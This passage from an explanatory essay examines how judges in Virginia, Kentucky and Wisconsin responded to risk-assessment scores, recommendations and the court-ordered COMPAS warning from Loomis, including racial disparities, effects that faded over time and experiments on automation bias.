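The tick shortened sentences near the threshold but didn't reduce incarceration overall, apparently because judges became harsher towards defendants without one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants have a tick. At the rates above, judges would give an alternative punishment to 176 of them and to 96 of the other 600, for a total of 272. If judges had also given 272 alternative punishments before the worksheet existed, the tick would have changed only who received them.

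The data fit this explanation. After courts introduced the worksheet, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest, although the worksheet never recommended a harsher sentence for anyone.

Virginia's separate worksheet for sex offenders, introduced in 2001, had the opposite result. A high score raises the upper end of the recommended sentence by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score leaves the recommendation unchanged. Defendants just above the lowest threshold received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it. Yet Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent overall. Judges seem to have treated a low score as a reason for leniency. Several told the researchers that one would help them defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffended.

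Sex offences made up only about 3 percent of the convictions, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But it is rare evidence from real courts that the absence of a flag can influence a decision as much as a flag does. If Spanish judges react the same way, VioGén's notice could increase protection in flagged cases while reducing it in the much larger number of unflagged ones. A study limited to flagged cases would show only the increase.

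### Leniency for young defendants

Sending higher-risk people to prison instead of lower-risk people should have reduced crime. One reason it didn't may be that the score predicts poorly. When one person who reoffends and one who doesn't are picked at random, the one who reoffends has the higher score only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for VioGén's main calculation. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with additional data, including race, and it reached only 59 percent. They think prediction is difficult here partly because the worksheet covers people with similar, fairly minor offences.

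The judges also had aims other than preventing crime. The table shows how sentences differed among defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The percentages are converted from the estimates in the appendix.

| Group | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
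| Black | 12% longer |

Youth adds many points to the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature. Stevenson and Doleac found that the worksheet made defendants under 23 more likely to be incarcerated, by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the score strictly. Judges' uneven use of the tool thus protected young defendants, a group that many people think deserves protection.

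Strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration. In one simulation in the appendix, every low-risk defendant avoids jail and prison, and incarceration falls by 19 percentage points. It falls by 7 points if those who faced prison instead receive a year in jail. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the study's conclusion that strict adherence would also have led to a small rise in reoffending and relatively longer sentences for young people. A legislature that mainly wanted fewer people in prison might accept those effects. But it could avoid much of the harm to young defendants by assigning fewer points for youth, which would make the risk scores somewhat less accurate.

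The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify. They persist among defendants who appeared before the same judge, so strict courts in areas with more Black residents are not the main explanation. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before 2002, so the gap does not show that the worksheet made disparities worse. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities, although they couldn't rule out a relative increase of 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences.

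Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores. The researchers used a rough measure to identify these judges, and they treat the result as a warning sign rather than a general finding.

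### Why the effect faded in Virginia

Virginia judges disagreed about how useful the score was. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (Monahan, Metz and Garrett, 2018), a statewide survey, found that a strong majority thought sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account. But only half always or almost always considered the worksheet's result, and 38 percent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." In interviews for *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019), some judges welcomed the tool, while others did not know what it did or what evidence supported it.

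Garrett and Monahan also examined sentencing data for *Judging Risk* and found that use of the tool varied greatly. Some of this variation may have depended on whether alternatives to prison were available locally, rather than on judges' opinions. A strong majority in the survey said that the alternatives in their area were inadequate at best, and research by Garrett and colleagues suggests that judges more often spare low-risk defendants prison in counties that offer options such as mental health treatment.

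Most judges in the survey opposed having to give written reasons for refusing an alternative punishment. Such a requirement might have made the tick more effective, as it seemed to do with prescription alerts in the Shanghai hospital. It would at least have shown how often judges refused because of the defendant rather than a lack of treatment places.

The tick's effect was largest in the first two years. Stevenson and Doleac repeated their threshold comparison for each later two-year period, and the difference was already smaller in the period that began one year later. In most periods after that, they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative punishment also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

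The Commission had raised the threshold by three points in July 2004, so some people with slightly higher scores also got ticks. That could explain part of the fall in the share, but the change affected few defendants. More likely, judges forgot the training, stopped noticing a familiar box, or tried the tool and didn't find it useful. The data don't show which of these happened. A refresher course might have restored the effect if judges had forgotten the training, but probably not if they had found the tool useless.

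The fading also creates a problem for research that uses the early data to design better tools. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions by 206 judges to test a score meant to remain fair even if judges follow it selectively. The simulation is based on the assumption that judges would respond to a new score as they did to the original one, even though their response to the original changed within a few years.

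In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac's main conclusion is still that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

### Kentucky's recommendation by telephone

Money bail can keep people in jail for months before trial. In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

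Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of the arrest, a court employee describes the case and the risk category to a judge, who decides in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. Between March 2011 and mid-2013, the category was based on points from 12 questions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

A man who has another case pending (7 points), an earlier conviction for a minor offence (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no confirmed local address (2) has 13 points, which puts him in the moderate-risk category. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and move him to high risk. The judge hears the category but not the points.

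House Bill 463, which came into force on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the risk category and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who wanted to demand money despite a recommendation for release had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough.

About 90 percent of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail, so the legislature was asking judges to make a big change. To match existing practice, it would have had to limit the recommendation to people with fewer than 4 points.

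### A rise that lost more than half its size

Stevenson studied what happened after the law took effect in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told the magazine.

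Her method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before a change with what happened afterwards. It works well for detecting a sudden jump, because few other things are likely to change in the same month, but less well for explaining a slow decline over four and a half years, because judges retire and the mix of arrests changes in that time. In 2013 Kentucky also replaced its 12 questions with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool used in Dane County, so some of the decline may reflect the new tool.

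Virginia provides better evidence that the prompt itself lost influence, because the threshold comparison uses defendants sentenced in the same period. Still, the two states' recommendations were different and both had their strongest effect soon after they were introduced, so a study that measures a flag only in its first year could easily overstate its effect in the fifth.

### The effect of the recommendation itself

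House Bill 463 also made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk rating, because judges had the same risk categories before and after June 2011. Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions and found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31 percent.

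She then looked at the threshold between 13 and 14 points. A simple comparison there would be misleading, because people with 14 points also have a more alarming label and are more likely to have a felony conviction. But both of these differences already existed before the law. In the three months before it, people just below the threshold were 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. Afterwards the difference was 13.7 points. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the recommendation:

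13.7 − 6.1 = 7.6 percentage points

That is almost half of the 16 percent rate among people with 14 points. The main weakness is that judges didn't have to consider the category before the law, so some of the change could come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges already took it into account in about 81 percent of cases, which would reduce the effect to 6.2 points. The estimate from before the law is also imprecise because it covers few months. Her data end in June 2013, before most of the period in which Stevenson saw the effect fade.

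Unlike in Virginia, judges did not seem to become harsher when there was no recommendation. High-risk defendants received bail without money about as often as before, possibly because very few of them had avoided money bail in the first place.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This explanation fits the results and Virginia judges' comments about low scores, but she doesn't observe judges' motives. They may have felt obliged to follow the law, or found it easier to agree with the recommendation than to think of a reason to override it.

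Judges can also use risk scores to defend harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial conditions. A judge in Spain could use VioGén's flag in the same way, to defend a device she had already decided to order.

### Same score, different bail

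The Kentucky recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical risk scores. Pruss, summarising an earlier version of Albright's research, writes that judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. She adds that the tool did not increase the total number of releases. That is compatible with a rise in releases without money bail, because some people who benefited would otherwise have paid bail and been released.

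Such a gap can arise in two ways. A judge may interpret the same category differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Stevenson as saying that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants but as higher risk for Black defendants. Or the judges who see the most Black defendants may follow the recommendation less often for defendants of every race.

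Albright found that differences between judges explain most of the gap. In a hypothetical example, one judge follows the recommendation in 60 percent of cases and has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, while another follows it in 40 percent and has 500 of each. Both judges treat the two groups alike, but 740 of the 1,400 white defendants (53 percent) benefit, compared with 260 of the 600 Black defendants (43 percent).

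Hiding the defendant's race from judges would not reduce the gap in this example, but persuading the second judge to follow the recommendation more often would. The result is the same for a Black defendant who stays in jail, whatever causes the gap. Judges in different parts of Kentucky also had different habits before the law took effect. Rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be in jail before trial than those in cities or suburbs, according to Stevenson's figures, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

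Albright's design provides stronger evidence of unequal use than the Virginia sentences because it measures how the gap changed when the recommendation was introduced. In Virginia, most of the evidence is a gap among people with the same score, which could have existed without the worksheet. An audit of VioGén's flag would face the same difficulty as the Virginia research. If judges ordered fewer forensic assessments for foreign-born women than for other flagged women, researchers would still have to find out whether the same judges treated the two groups differently, whether the foreign-born women lived in areas with fewer doctors, and whether the difference existed before the flag.

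Appeals are unlikely to correct uneven use. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 case in which a Virginia defendant objected to a recommended sentence that his risk score had lengthened. The appeals court held that the trial judge could follow the recommendation or not, as long as the sentence stayed within the legal limits of two to ten years. It did not examine how much the judge had relied on the score. An individual defendant can hardly prove unequal treatment under such a rule, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases.

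Kentucky also tried removing the judge's discretion for minor cases. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. It cut their total time in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Automatic release prevents judges from returning to old habits, but it also prevents them from spotting the unusual case. That trade-off may be reasonable when the charge is minor, but it would be much harder to accept if the danger were that someone would be killed.

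## Wisconsin: a printed warning about the score

When a pre-sentence report in Wisconsin contains a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, it must also include a written list of reasons to be wary of that score. Unlike an automated flag, the list prompts judges to look more closely at the software's own output. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set this requirement in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider the tool at sentencing but limited how they may use it.

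### Loomis and his three bars

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce a bar chart scoring three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. His pre-sentence report cautioned that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether somebody goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in deciding the appropriate sentence. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious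 and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that it takes gender into account. His expert witness testified that sentencing judges didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

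### What the court allowed, and what it ordered

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could not see the formula, but he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. The court thought a sentence was still individualized if the judge weighed the score along with other factors. It accepted the use of gender in the scores because including it makes predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on gender.

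Wisconsin judges may not use the COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. But judges may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to separate from deciding who goes there. In Virginia, judges seem to have become harsher towards people who weren't marked as low-risk, and a low COMPAS score could have the same side effect.

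The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the judge cited both the risk tools and his record on supervision, but the two overlapped. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and his report included at least five returns to custody while on parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation, so part of the same record probably counted twice.

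The court then ordered a written advisement listing these limits. It should also contain five cautions:

- Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors or determines the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
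- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison and probation authorities to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted the list updated as new research appeared. If Wisconsin completed a validation study, for example, the fourth caution would have to change.

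### 878 former jurors and fifty old cases

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They used fifty past cases and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers then varied the warning and the task.

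| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Estimates and confidence changed, bail decisions did not |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain language plus information on the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision before seeing the machine's prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
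| Feedback and a reward for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less |

A warning can change an estimate without changing the decision. Suppose a juror refuses bail whenever she thinks the chance of a new crime is above 50 percent. The machine's prediction raises her estimate from 55 to 70 percent, and the warning lowers it to 62. She refuses bail at all three estimates. A warning of this strength could change her decision only in a borderline case.

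The most discouraging result is in the last row of the table, where the strong graphical warnings finally made people follow the machine less, but had a larger effect when its advice was closer to the truth. Warnings could do harm even if they reduced reliance on good and bad advice equally. Suppose the machine is right in 66 of 100 cases, a juror is right in 60, and they disagree in 30. In each of those 30 cases exactly one of them is right, so the machine is right in 18 and the juror in 12. She gets 18 of them right if she always follows the machine, but only 9 + 6 = 15 on average if a warning leads her to follow her own view in a random half.

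A warning helps only if people depart from the advice in the right cases. Dyevre points out that judges have information a tool lacks, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, but that irrelevant things like their own fatigue also affect them. Telling a judge to trust the score less gives more weight to both kinds of influence.

### Would judges react differently?

Nobody went to jail because of what these jurors decided, and they didn't have to defend their decisions on appeal. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) makes a similar point about crowdsourced studies in which lay people only make predictions, but argues that such studies can still reveal general patterns. Judges also have years of practice and may have firm opinions about the local tool. Dyevre notes that many often override risk tools. If a judge already gives the score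 little weight, a warning has little over-reliance to correct, so warnings might have no effect on judges either, though for a different reason.

Better evidence about professionals comes from Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*. They surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including some judges, and compared how much participants used advice from an algorithm and from people. When predicting new offences, participants used the algorithm's advice more than advice from peers or an experienced judge. When choosing a sentence, they used it about as much as a judge's advice, but less than advice from a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

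Yet the same people expressed scepticism about algorithms. Kennedy and colleagues also cite earlier research that found surprisingly little correlation between how much people say they trust a computer system and how much they use it. So a judge could agree with every word of a printed caution and still follow the score.

The study is limited as evidence about warnings because it compared sources of advice and mixed judges with police officers, paralegals and others. Using an algorithm's advice more than a colleague's is not necessarily over-reliance, since the algorithm may predict better.

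A general caution seems unlikely to change judges' decisions much. There is much less reason to expect it to backfire as the warnings did in the experiment, because that happened only when the researchers combined feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings. A more direct test would compare how closely Wisconsin's sentences followed COMPAS scores before and after July 2016, among defendants with similar crimes and records.

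### Feedback, fewer prompts and thinking first

Some remedies change when or how people receive the advice. Ujué Agudo suggests that judges could decide before they see the score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the court's warnings didn't change bail decisions, whether or not participants had decided first. That result is about the warnings, so it doesn't show whether deciding first reduces reliance on the machine.

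Feedback is hard to provide in court because nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and it may take years to learn how the others behaved. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises this problem in a mathematical model of how judges respond to risk scores. In one version, a judge starts following recommendations only after they have appeared in a large enough share of her past cases. In another, she can respond to only a limited number of high-risk predictions, so she reacts less when there are many. These are assumptions, not findings about real judges, but they suggest that a remedy tested in a few cases might work differently once it appears in every file. Printing the same warning on every report could also easily cause alert fatigue.

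*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision, which would spare judges repeated advice they don't need. In a criminal court, however, judges might take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias. The system would have to make clear whether it gave no advice because it had found little danger or because the judge was predicted to decide well without help.

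### How much should a judge discount the score?

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the ruling, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warning would fail. Its main objection is that judges can't tell from a general call for scepticism how much to discount a score. The caution about minority offenders mentions "questions" without naming the studies or explaining how serious the problem is. Judges can't work this out themselves, because the formula is secret and most of them don't understand such tools. The comment adds that official support for risk assessment pressures judges to use it, and that a high score can anchor even a judge who knows its weaknesses. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

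The caution about minority offenders shows how difficult discounting is. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that COMPAS falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, an analysis that Northpointe disputes. Consider these invented figures for 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Rated high | Rated high and reoffended | Rated low | Rated low and reoffended |
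|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 500 | 300 | 500 | 150 |
| White defendants | 250 | 150 | 750 | 225 |

Of the 550 Black defendants who didn't reoffend, 200 (36 percent) had a high rating, compared with 100 of 625 white defendants (16 percent). The false alarm rate is more than twice as high for Black defendants, yet in both groups 60 percent of the people with a high rating reoffended. A judge who discounts a Black defendant's high rating will underestimate his risk if these figures measure crime accurately, but some discount is right if they partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. The printed caution gives the judge no way to determine which is the case or how large the discount should be.

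A more useful warning would state how many of 100 people with the same score reoffended in Wisconsin. Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave their participants general information about low accuracy, but a tool can be unreliable overall and still give a good estimate for people with a particular score. Courts often lack the research needed for such a warning. Dyevre found that very few validation studies check whether predicted probabilities match what happens, for instance whether about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend.

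The Harvard comment supports stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret formulas or restricting their use until more studies are done. Excluding the score would prevent judges from relying on it too much. Whether sentences would improve depends on how well judges estimate risk without it, and there is no published error rate for those estimates either.

### Reasons that a higher court can check

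Defenders of the ruling can reply that the judge is responsible for the sentence, so the court was right not to prescribe a discount. A fixed discount would be another formula that a judge could follow as mechanically as the score. The cautions also help defence lawyers, because if a prosecutor cites a high score as a reason for a longer sentence, the lawyer can show that the same report rules this out.

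The duty to give independent reasons has more force than the cautions, because a higher court can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain the reasoning behind it. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence.

In practice, this protection is weaker than it sounds. A defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis could cite the judge's own words about the risk tools and still lost, partly because the judge later said that the score had made no difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge may have been right, but judges can't easily know how they would have decided without a number they have already seen.

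Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but would have also required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the individual defendant. This would give an appeals court more to review than a statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. It would also require judges to understand the tool, which even the Wisconsin Supreme Court had trouble doing. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief about it, but the court refused.
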